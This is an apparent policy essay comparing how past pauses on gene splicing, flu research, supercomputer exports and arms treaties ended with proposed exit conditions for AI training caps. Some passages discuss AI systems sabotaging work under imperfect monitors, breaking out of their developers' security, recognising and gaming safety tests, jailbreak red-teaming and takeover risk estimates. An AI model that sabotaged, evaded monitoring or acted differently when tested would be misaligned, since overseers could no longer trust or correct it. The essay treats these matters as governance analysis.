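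Something like this happened on a small scale in the 2000s. When the United States refurbished its W76 warheads, it found that it could no longer make a material code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and nearly everyone who knew it had retired or left. Engineers took years to learn how to make the material again.

The argument hardly applies to stored weights. People can copy a model perfectly in minutes or hours without understanding how it was trained. Running it takes some skill, but far less than training it, and many thousands of programmers have that skill. Weights are also easier to preserve than a warhead. Half of a warhead's tritium decays about every 12 years, so people who know how the warhead works have to maintain it, while a file of weights only needs copying to a new disk now and then.

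The argument applies better to the methods for training new models. Published papers explain the main ideas but leave out many details of how to prepare the data or keep a very large training run from failing. Some of this knowledge exists only inside a few companies. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions partly by arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. If those companies closed their research groups for ten years, some of the knowledge could disappear.

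It is hard to judge how much would disappear. Moonshot and other developers have come within months of the leading companies, so much of the know-how must already be in several places. Code and records of experiments also preserve more of the work than a weapons designer's notes did. Unlike a stored warhead, an old AI model could also help a new team develop its successor. A model that already led a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks would probably be of some use.

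The know-how for making advanced chips may be easier to lose, since very few companies can make them and much of their skill comes from running the factories every day. A decades-long halt that also closed those factories might make AI research much harder to restart, but it would not remove the models people had already stored.

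## How earlier controls on lasting hazards ended

Scientists and governments have restricted work on gene splicing and nuclear weapons, and later lifted some of those restrictions even though the capability remained. How they did so is a better guide to ending AI controls than epidemics and bank runs are.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if such bacteria escaped. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg and a small group published a letter in July 1974 asking for a moratorium until an international conference had assessed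 the hazards and scientists had developed ways to contain them. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium.

About 150 scientists attended the conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed that most of the experiments could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. Nobody had yet shown that the experiments were safe. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky later described the difficulty of finding out how dangerous the work was without doing experiments, and so taking at least a small risk.

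The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed cabinets behind airlocks, and banned a few experiments. They also set three levels of biological containment, which relied on weakened bacteria. At the second level, the inserted DNA had to survive in no more than one in 100 million bacteria under conditions like those outside the laboratory.

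On the day NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a ban that would have stopped the research at Harvard and MIT. The council chose a temporary halt instead and appointed a board of residents who were not experts in the field. After several months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the work with some precautions beyond NIH's, and the council agreed in February 1977.

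New evidence then led scientists to see the work as less dangerous. In 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that inserting foreign DNA could not turn the laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. NIH researchers also put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. Most of the mice stayed uninfected, so the virus was far less dangerous in this form than by itself. NIH relaxed its rules over the following years, as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers failed to appear (Xconomy, *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”*, 2015).

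The absence of accidents was better evidence than low case numbers during a lockdown, because many laboratories were doing the experiments all that time.

The moratorium ended because a safeguard was available, and the rules were later relaxed because the threat model had changed. The argument about AI allows controls to be lifted or relaxed for either reason. But the relaxation took longer than the evidence required, partly because the 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revision, and proposals to change them could look like attempts to break them. Even so, the episode probably delayed the field by no more than two or three years.

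The guidelines are still in force after half a century, but biologists can now do most of the work they cover with little formality. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing them with rules that would cover all biological hazards and remove paperwork for low-risk research (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

### A 60-day pause that lasted a year

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from person to person. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Their two papers caused an outcry. In January 2012, flu researchers around the world announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013, *Transmission studies resume for avian flu*).

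According to Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends*, the researchers wanted time to explain the benefits and safety of their work to the public, and to let governments and funders review their policies. The pause lasted a year. On 23 January 2013, 40 researchers declared it over because its aims had been met "in some countries" and nearly met in others. *Post-Discussion, Scientists End Voluntary Avian Flu Moratorium* (Breindl, 2013) reports that they kept the pause in place for countries that had not yet decided on conditions for the research.

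The United States was one of those countries. Fouchier said the group had not waited for it because nobody knew how long it would take. *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that he expected to restart within weeks the part of his work that NIH did not fund, while Kawaoka had to wait for the American rules.

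Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible". He pointed out that no one independent had weighed the research's risks against its benefits, and that people involved in the work had dominated the official meetings. *Nature* also regretted the lack of an independent assessment, but thought the year had led to better explanations of the precautions and closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits.

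The researchers cited revised rules as a safeguard, but they also judged for themselves whether the rules were good enough, and many of them wanted to get back to work. Cambridge had avoided this conflict of interest by using a board of residents, but its members had to learn the science as they went along.

The pause also did nothing to control existing results. A US advisory board had asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full in May and June 2012. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, still worried a year after the pause began that terrorists or careless laboratories might use the results. If AI companies stopped training new models but published the weights of their old ones, their halt would likewise do nothing to control the old models.

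### The American pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes a germ so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts, often to learn which natural strains to fear. On 17 October 2014, the US government paused new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better able to spread between them through the air. It lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, three years and two months later.

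The federal pause on funding gain-of-function research ended in 2017 because the Department of Health and Human Services had finished a review framework, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Under the framework, a panel from several disciplines would examine risky proposals before the department funded them. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) reports that the framework was a condition for lifting the pause.

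The framework's release was a clear exit criterion, since anyone could see whether it had happened. But nobody had to show that the framework lowered the risk, and it was less clear whether it was any good. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that experts welcomed the framework but still did not know how researchers should publish dangerous findings. In Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, NIH director Francis Collins said that it was not a big change, because NIH had continued to assess and fund some of these experiments during the pause.

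The government issued a broader policy in 2024 to replace the framework, but it never took effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the policy was due to start on 6 May 2025, and President Trump ordered a replacement the day before. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) blamed the previous administration for weak oversight and said COVID-19 had revealed the risk. It suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research "at least until" a new policy was complete. The new policy was supposed to take 120 days.

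The policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and the suspension continued. A week later, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explained that the government would lift the suspension once agencies had issued guidance and set up the new review mechanisms, and that every project NIH had flagged would stay paused until then. The single outside review body was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November, although the policy elsewhere gives departments until January 2027. The phrase "at least until" allowed the suspension to run this long. An AI company that accepted a halt on similar terms would know the earliest date it could end but not the latest.

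Some of the work will not resume when the suspension ends. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) permanently bars federal money for research that has a "substantial risk" of making a germ more dangerous in one of seven ways, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that merely could have such a result goes to the review body. The two categories are hard to tell apart, and researchers who fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are broad enough to hinder preparation for outbreaks.

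Biologists could do much the same things to viruses in 2014, 2017 and 2025, but the government's trust in the review of their work changed. The government lifted the pause in 2017 because it thought a framework was an adequate safeguard, and a later government disagreed. The hazard remained, so that disagreement was enough to bring the control back. A company that resumed AI research because a regulator approved its safeguards could face the same reversal without having done anything wrong.

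### Computers that outran the limit

For decades, the United States restricted exports of its fastest computers because other countries could use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. It measured their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1991, the government counted a machine as a supercomputer if it reached 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised the threshold to 1,500.

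From 1996, the licence rules depended on the destination. The table shows the speed above which an exporter needed a licence to sell to about 50 countries that worried American officials, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
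| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

In a little over six years, the limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold, doubling about every 16 months, and the limit for military buyers rose 95-fold. Officials raised the limits because ordinary business machines kept reaching them and the government did not think it could control products sold in huge numbers, not because they had concluded that fast computers were harmless. In 1999, Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to fall under the restrictions, and Apple advertised this.

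Seymour Goodman and two colleagues explained the reasoning in a 1995 study for the government. An export limit on computer speed makes sense only if it is above the speed of machines that buyers can easily get anyway and below the speed needed for the most worrying military uses. As ordinary computers improve, the lower bound rises, and once it passes the upper bound, no limit can meet both conditions.

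Even the higher limits may have achieved little. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, judged the system ineffective because buyers could match a fast computer's performance by linking many slower ones that needed no licence.

These increases are the counterexample that the first statement of the argument allowed for. The government relaxed a control on a lasting hazard even though no safeguard had matured, no inspector had verified anything, and a weapon designer could do as much with 28,000 MTOPS as before. The decision was probably sensible, since a limit that buyers can easily get around costs exporters money and protects nobody. So the argument fails as a forecast of what governments will do, though the exports did not become any safer.

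The same thing could happen quickly to AI controls. If open-weight models stay about four months behind the best closed ones, a rule that keeps companies from offering a certain capability would do little to limit access to it after those few months, unless the rule also applied to open-weight developers. The government would then have good reason to drop the rule at a time when more people than ever had the capability.

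A government that drops a control as futile may later impose a similar one. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, this time largely because of AI. Many manufacturers had made business computers, but very few companies could make these chips, so the government could again hope to control the supply.

### Treaties without a finish line

Finke surveyed the termination clauses of eight arms control and environmental agreements, counting the two on the ozone layer as one. None of the eight has specific criteria for ending the agreement altogether. The clauses mostly set out how a single country can leave while the treaty's aim is unmet.

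| Agreement | Duration | How a country can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until a party ended it | Two years' notice, no reason needed |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then extended indefinitely in 1995 | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
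| START, 1991 | 15 years, with extensions of five | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X says three.)

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships of five powers to 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan came to resent its smaller share and gave notice in December 1934. Under the treaty, a single power's notice ended the limits for everyone two years later. The limits ended because one power no longer thought they were a good deal, although the five had become no less dangerous to each other.

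START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union and let each side check the other's compliance through inspections. It expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 for ten years, and the two countries extended it once, by five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Verification made these limits credible while they lasted, but their end did not depend on it. Both treaties expired on set dates, even though each country could still destroy the other.

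The other two treaties have no end date. A country may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea used this clause in 2003, citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and many governments still do not accept that it left legally. No country has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme while remaining a member, as President Boris Yeltsin later admitted. An AI agreement without verification could likewise stay in force for decades while one party ignored it.

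A changed view of the threat ended one treaty in the survey. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles so that neither superpower could hope to strike first and survive retaliation. The United States withdrew in 2002. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty kept his government from protecting Americans against terrorists and rogue states, and pointed out that the Soviet Union no longer existed. A government can therefore abandon a control because its view of the threat has changed, even if the original danger has not shrunk. For example, a government might leave an AI agreement if it decided that falling behind a rival was a worse threat than losing control of its own systems.

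Finke's finding is consistent with the claim that a lasting hazard gives a government no natural moment to stop, since diplomats who restricted nuclear and biological weapons presumably did not expect those weapons to become harmless. But the survey is small, and there are simpler explanations for the missing criteria. Under the international law of treaties, the parties can end an agreement at any time if they all consent, so they don't have to agree beforehand on what would count as success. Governments also like to keep the decision for themselves.

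The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is unusual because the hazard it controls does recede. The chemicals break down over decades once people stop releasing them, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. But the protocol has no clause that would end it on recovery, and no country has withdrawn. Manufacturers found substitutes, so few people would gain from going back to the old chemicals. A permanent limit on AI research would probably be harder to sustain, because people would have to give up more.

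### Where AI is harder

The reviews in these cases were slow. The H5N1 researchers needed six times as long as they had planned, the first gain-of-function framework took three years and two months, and the policy due in 120 days took over 14 months. Unlike viruses in freezers, AI models could improve during a review, even under a cap on training computation. With efficiency tripling every year, a training run at the cap after three years and two months would match one that used about 32 times as much computation at the start.

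Some of the older technologies also advanced quickly. In a case study of Asilomar, Katja Grace notes that recombinant DNA technology was only a few years old at the time and advancing quickly. But biologists fairly soon had evidence that the danger was smaller than they had feared, so further advances mattered less. Computers also advanced quickly, but there was no such reassuring evidence, and the government repeatedly had to loosen its controls on them.

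The number of parties to an agreement also matters. Five countries signed the Washington treaty and two signed START. Fewer companies train the most capable AI models than there were laboratories splicing genes in 1975, which should make it easier for them to agree on a halt. However, most academic biologists depended on public grants, so NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money. AI companies raise their own money, and they have much more to gain from breaking an agreement than a biologist had from publishing one more paper. The 2026 gain-of-function policy has the same weakness because it largely excludes privately funded research, and the government would need a new law to stop all of that research.

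The biggest difference from AI is probably in the testing. Biologists could measure how many weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory without the bacteria changing their behaviour because they were being tested, but an AI model may recognise a test and act accordingly. The strain of *E. coli* also stayed the same, so every laboratory that used it could learn something about its own risk from one good experiment. Each new AI model is a different system from the one that passed the last test, and usually a more capable one.

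## Exit conditions that have been proposed for AI

Since no treaty offered an exit criterion that an AI agreement could copy, Finke drew up seven possible conditions and graded them for a hypothetical agreement that caps the computation used to train a model. In this scenario, the NATO countries and China have signed, but some countries with weaker AI industries have not. Once a condition is met, the parties raise the cap, and they can repeat this until the cap no longer restricts anyone.

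Finke judges each condition by four standards, listed here from most to least important:

- **accuracy:** the condition holds when AI development has become safe enough and not before, even if companies try to satisfy it only on paper
- **sovereignty:** a country that changes its mind about the risks still has a way out
- **verifiability:** everyone can tell whether the condition holds
- **precedent:** a similar condition has worked in earlier treaties

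| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
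| Conditions that a new body writes later | – | High | – | Medium |

(Finke's text rates the precedent for having no condition as low, although the table gives it a medium.)

One proposed condition is preparedness, which includes AI safety research and society's ability to cope with, for example, cyberattacks or mass unemployment. It is the only condition that accurately reflects the danger, but it is hard to tell when there is enough. A date is much easier to check but has little to do with the danger.

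Finke therefore recommends agreeing on the limits first and the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI systems, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study the ozone layer before deciding what to do about it. Finke's limits would apply from the start, though, because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

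A country could also leave on four months' notice, citing extraordinary events. Finke is mainly thinking of a case where a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to train at the cap and begins building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice immediately would be free to train by the time the data centre was ready.

This plan at least sets a deadline for deciding the exit conditions. Its weakness is that extending the cap requires agreement, so a government that wanted the cap gone could reject every proposed condition and wait for the five years to pass. Finke suggests that a chosen group of countries could approve the conditions without the rest, which would make it harder for one government to block agreement.

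### Quiet years under a cap

Finke gives the absence of incidents a medium grade for accuracy, which seems generous, since Finke also calls it weak evidence.

Suppose officials think it equally likely that unrestricted AI development would be fairly safe or very dangerous. The cap keeps AI systems relatively weak, so the chance of a catastrophe while it applies is small either way, say 0.1% a year if AI is fairly safe and 2% a year if it is dangerous. Five years without a catastrophe are then 99.5% likely if AI is fairly safe and about 90% likely if it is dangerous. After five such years, the officials should raise their estimate of the probability that AI is fairly safe from 50% to only about 52%.

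A catastrophe would raise the estimated probability that AI is dangerous from 50% to about 95%, a much larger change than a period without incidents would produce. The absence of incidents is therefore a poor reason to lift a cap, though an incident would be a good reason to keep one.

Smaller incidents are common enough to count. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 of them in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors. A government could not realistically wait for a year with none, so it would have to choose an acceptable number. A falling count would be good evidence that controls on misuse work for existing systems, but much weaker evidence that they would work for a more capable system, which might do harm in new ways. Anyone who wanted to keep the cap in place could also cause incidents on purpose.

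Officials would learn more by raising the cap in small steps, but if the result was bad, any model companies had trained under the higher cap would still exist.

### Safeguards for the next model

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed that AI developers pause work together whenever one of their models fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The model's developer isolates it, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest this threshold could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause, so that the model has to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. Otherwise, a developer might adjust the model until it barely passed the old tests, without making it much safer.

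Alaga and Schuett do not say what the tests should be, and they expect the decision to require discretion, so it matters a lot who makes it. Developers that had stopped only because of a rival's model would probably be impatient to resume, while one that had fallen behind might welcome a pause to catch up. Developers could decide individually or together, or leave the decision to a shared auditor or a regulator. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor particularly promising.

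Davidson proposed safeguards for the hazard behind an acceleration warning, AI that speeds up AI research. He considers AI very dangerous if it can triple a company's pace of software progress compared with 2020 to 2023. His warning sign comes earlier, when a company has made three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI is a plausible cause. At that point, the company should pause unless it already has protective measures, of which he thinks these matter most:

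- security that would stop a well-resourced government from stealing the model's weights, and stop the company's own best AI systems from breaking out
- alignment, containment and monitoring good enough to keep a misaligned AI system from corrupting the development of its successors
- an outside organisation that has to approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly

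A company that had all this in place before the warning would not need to pause. But meeting the standard once would not be enough. The security has to hold against the company's best AI systems, even after they become better at hacking than any person, so each new model makes the requirement stricter.

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a general form for such rules: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place. A company that asks to end a halt usually wants to train a more capable model, so its safeguards must be adequate for the new model's capabilities.

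Suppose a monitoring program misses one in every 1,000 attempts at sabotage. If the company's AI systems make ten attempts a year, the program misses one about once a century. If their successors make 1,000 attempts a year, it misses about one a year, even though its miss rate hasn't changed. The successors may also be better at hiding their sabotage, which would raise the miss rate.

Showing that a safeguard works is difficult even for a model that already exists. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system. Nobody found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people found such methods within five days.

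The most demanding safeguard condition comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to prevent the development of AI that is smarter than people at every mental task. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, the cap in the earlier example, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift these restrictions if there were:

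- a strong field of alignment research that had been solving problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that its methods would work for superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a single AI project under global monitoring that proceeds with due caution

One proposed exit condition is a working alignment method, which its proponents think might take decades to develop. Their main reason is that the method has to work the first time anyone uses it on a system that could take over from people. Researchers can test it beforehand only on weaker systems, and they couldn't try again if it failed on the stronger one.

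That reasoning also makes their exit criterion harder to interpret. During the halt, researchers would build a record of success on models that were not supposed to become more capable. However long that record, the experts would still have to predict whether the methods would work on a system unlike any they had studied. A consensus among them seems necessary, but they would be agreeing on an extrapolation. Raising the limit in small steps would shorten each extrapolation, although at some point a system would still have to cross the line.

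Finke considers asking experts narrower questions instead, such as whether anyone has built a useful AI system with a mathematical proof that it will not produce harmful output. This would be an excellent exit criterion if anyone could meet it, but many AI developers treat the problem as unsolvable. Another possible criterion is that researchers can explain all of a system's output from the concepts it uses internally, but nobody has yet agreed on a test for that.

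AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes that the government set a maximum level of risk and that independent assessors with as much access as employees estimate each company's risk. A company could go ahead if it had a strong enough safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard would rise automatically because a more capable model would need a stronger argument to stay under the same limit. The paper recommends starting with simpler rules, such as a complete pause, and replacing them once this system is ready.

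In the group's example, AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the rule would reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, the limit would be roughly 1% per company per month. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group admits that its limit is enormously high. A government that adopted it would be requiring the lowest risk possible without losing its lead, and that risk could still be far too high.

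### Compliance and safety

Scher and colleagues have much more detailed plans for checking that everyone obeys the halt than for checking that ending it is safe. Governments would track down AI chips, and inspectors would have physical access to data centres. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Officials would also interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, since probably no more than tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research.

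These checks could confirm that nobody had trained a forbidden model. They could not establish that lifting the ban would be safe, because they would not reveal what such a model would do.

Proof of compliance still matters because it removes one of the strongest reasons to abandon a pause. According to Scher and colleagues, a Chinese company might take about six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. A government that suspected its rival of cheating would worry about losing ground from the start.

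ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the worry about Chinese competition is somewhat exaggerated. Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. If American companies slowed down, their Chinese competitors would have fewer new models and methods to learn from. The United States might therefore be able to slow down without complete proof that China was doing the same. But the estimate is for partial measures, such as limits on computation or delayed releases. If American companies stopped entirely for years, China could eventually overtake them.

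A government has a reason to leave the agreement if compliance checks fail, although the danger remains. Even after ten years of successful checks, the next model may be just as dangerous as it would have been at the start. Relatedly, Finke says the tools for checking the limits might have little in common with those for checking the exit conditions.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) calls a complete halt "red-lighting" and approving further steps "green-lighting". (He works at Anthropic but writes for himself.) Countries that only want a halt need proof that the others have stopped. If they also want to approve new models together, they need a shared way to judge safety, which Carlsmith expects to be harder to organise. An international body might have to see a model's algorithms, which the developer and its government would prefer to keep secret.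 The body might also concentrate AI development in very few hands.

Finke recommends agreeing on the halt first and working out later how to approve safe development. Carlsmith sees a problem with this, because research on algorithms is hard to monitor, and any chips that escape the halt become more useful as algorithms improve. If the halt starts to weaken after a few years, governments will need an approval process sooner than they expected.

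Better verification can help end a control in one situation, when a government bans all large training runs because its inspectors can't tell runs with proper safeguards from runs without them. Once inspectors can tell the difference, the government could replace the ban with a rule requiring the safeguards. But this works only if good enough safeguards exist, so verification is not really an independent ground for lifting a control.

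### When the threat looks different

A government may change its view of the threat because research has refuted the danger, because defences have improved, or because the capability has spread so widely that the control no longer keeps it from anyone. The first two are good reasons to think the risk is lower, but the third usually means it is higher.

Biologists refuted some of their own fears about gene splicing by giving altered bacteria to mice. For AI-driven AI research, the equivalent might be strong evidence that progress depends on ever larger experiments, so that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. A government that had halted the research because it feared such an explosion could then lift the halt or replace it with a limit on chips. But a halt would stop many of the experiments that could produce this evidence. Exempting research on how fast AI can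 improve itself would help, but would be risky because the same experiments could show companies how to go faster.

Better defences might allow some controls to end. Such defences also count as safeguards, so the two grounds for ending controls overlap. Scher and colleagues are sceptical, arguing that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where the defence eventually wins, AI systems may be able to attack important computer networks before defenders have secured them. The researchers think it overwhelmingly likely that AI will lead to at least one new technology that is catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

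They may be right, but their prediction has little evidence behind it so far. The prediction also matters less if a control has a narrow purpose. If a government restricts a model because it could attack power grids, it can lift the restriction once engineers have secured the grids. Secure grids would not be enough to end a halt on training that the government imposed because it feared AI systems would take over. Officials who issue an acceleration warning should therefore write down which harm they fear and how it would come about. Otherwise, nobody will be able to say later whether the defences are good enough.

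A control can become pointless once the capability it restricts has spread, as happened with American limits on computer exports. Several proposals for AI allow for this. Finke's withdrawal clause is mainly for a country that fears an outsider will overtake it. International treaty law has a similar exception for a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI could qualify. Davidson would let a company exceed its own speed limit if it would otherwise fall behind "a demonstrably less cautious competitor". The AI Futures Project would relax its risk limit if China accelerated.

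Perhaps few governments or companies would accept a control without such an exception. A careful company that stops while a reckless one continues may also make the outcome worse. But these exceptions let a control end just when the world has become more dangerous, and they give each party a motive to call its rivals reckless.

### Dates, votes and permanent bans

Some proposals would end a control, or refuse to end it, for reasons that have little to do with safeguards, verification or the threat.

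In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired" pause on the training of new frontier models. Factories would switch from making chips that can train such models to making chips that can only run existing ones. Some of the new chips could have the weights of an approved model built in. The older chips would gradually go out of use. Three of the researchers, the Berkeley professors Barry Eichengreen, Will Fithian and Wesley Holliday, write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that the pause could last a decade or more. They name no test for when training could safely resume.

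The ten years are an estimate of how long countries could sustain the pause, and might be much too long or too short for alignment research. The estimate depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, which would be very hard to hide. If efficiency tripled every year, the same training run after ten years would need the computing power of fewer than two of those chips. If it rose 1.5-fold a year, the run would need about 1,700. The pause would probably slow research on efficiency, but even much slower gains could make cheating easier to hide.

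A hardwired pause is less likely than a simple cap to end in a sudden jump, because companies would first have to buy new training chips.

A fixed term can also apply to each new model. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

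In late 2025, a coalition of AI researchers, Nobel Prize winners, policymakers and others demanded a ban on developing superintelligence. According to Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, they wanted the ban to last until scientists agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably, with strong public buy-in. Scientific agreement is a judgement about safeguards, while public buy-in concerns who has the right to accept the remaining risk. The public could therefore vote for a dangerous system or refuse a safe one.

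Requiring consent as well seems fair, since everyone would bear the risk, but consent would be hard to measure. A government could use an election, a referendum or opinion polls, and might get a different answer from each. It is also unclear whether people in one country could consent to a risk for people everywhere else.

Finke's table and the list by Scher and colleagues both include a single global AI project. Companies often justify their speed by pointing to competitors, and a project without competitors could spend more time on safety. But its managers would still have to decide when it was safe to build the next model, so this condition mostly gives that decision to people under less pressure. The project could also become more powerful than some of the countries backing it, and if the treaty required a particular country to join, that country could keep the limits in force by refusing.

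Others propose no exit condition. Finke mentions authors who think that people should never develop AI beyond a certain level. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to ban superintelligence now, without waiting for another warning. A permanent ban is consistent with the argument about AI, because it implies that no safeguard will ever be good enough. But it does not avoid the practical problem. Scher and colleagues warn that if algorithms keep improving at the historical rate, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous. The ban would therefore have to suppress research permanently or extend its inspections to more and more machines.

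Another alternative is to slow down without stopping. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes one of the scenario's writers as saying that development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a looser plan, with flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Under both plans, officials would make many small decisions about the next step rather than one large decision to end a halt. Each step would still need suitable safeguards.

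The three grounds explain fairly well what makes it safer to lift a control, though verification depends on the other two. A date or a vote can end a control, but it makes the next model safer only if people use the time to prepare. The three grounds do not cover every sensible reason to lift a control, because a government might decide to accept a risk it cannot reduce.

### If nobody can prove safety

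Matthew Barnett objected to open-ended pauses in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that a pause that lasts until someone shows AI is safe may continue by default, because nobody may ever be able to show that. He distinguished moratoriums that ended quickly, such as the one on recombinant DNA, from those that became lasting bans, such as those on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests.

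The treaty draft gives him some support. Scher and colleagues expect their halt to last for decades, and they believe nobody can test an alignment method in advance on the systems that matter most. Officials would also have personal reasons to wait. People would blame them if they lifted the pause and a disaster followed, but few would blame them for the absence of a medicine that AI might have discovered.

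One reply is that governments need not require proof of safety. The AI Futures Project's risk limit would let a company continue even if a considerable risk remained. Finke's five-year term avoids Barnett's problem of an endless pause because the limits expire unless the parties agree to extend them, but they could therefore end before anyone had made AI safe.

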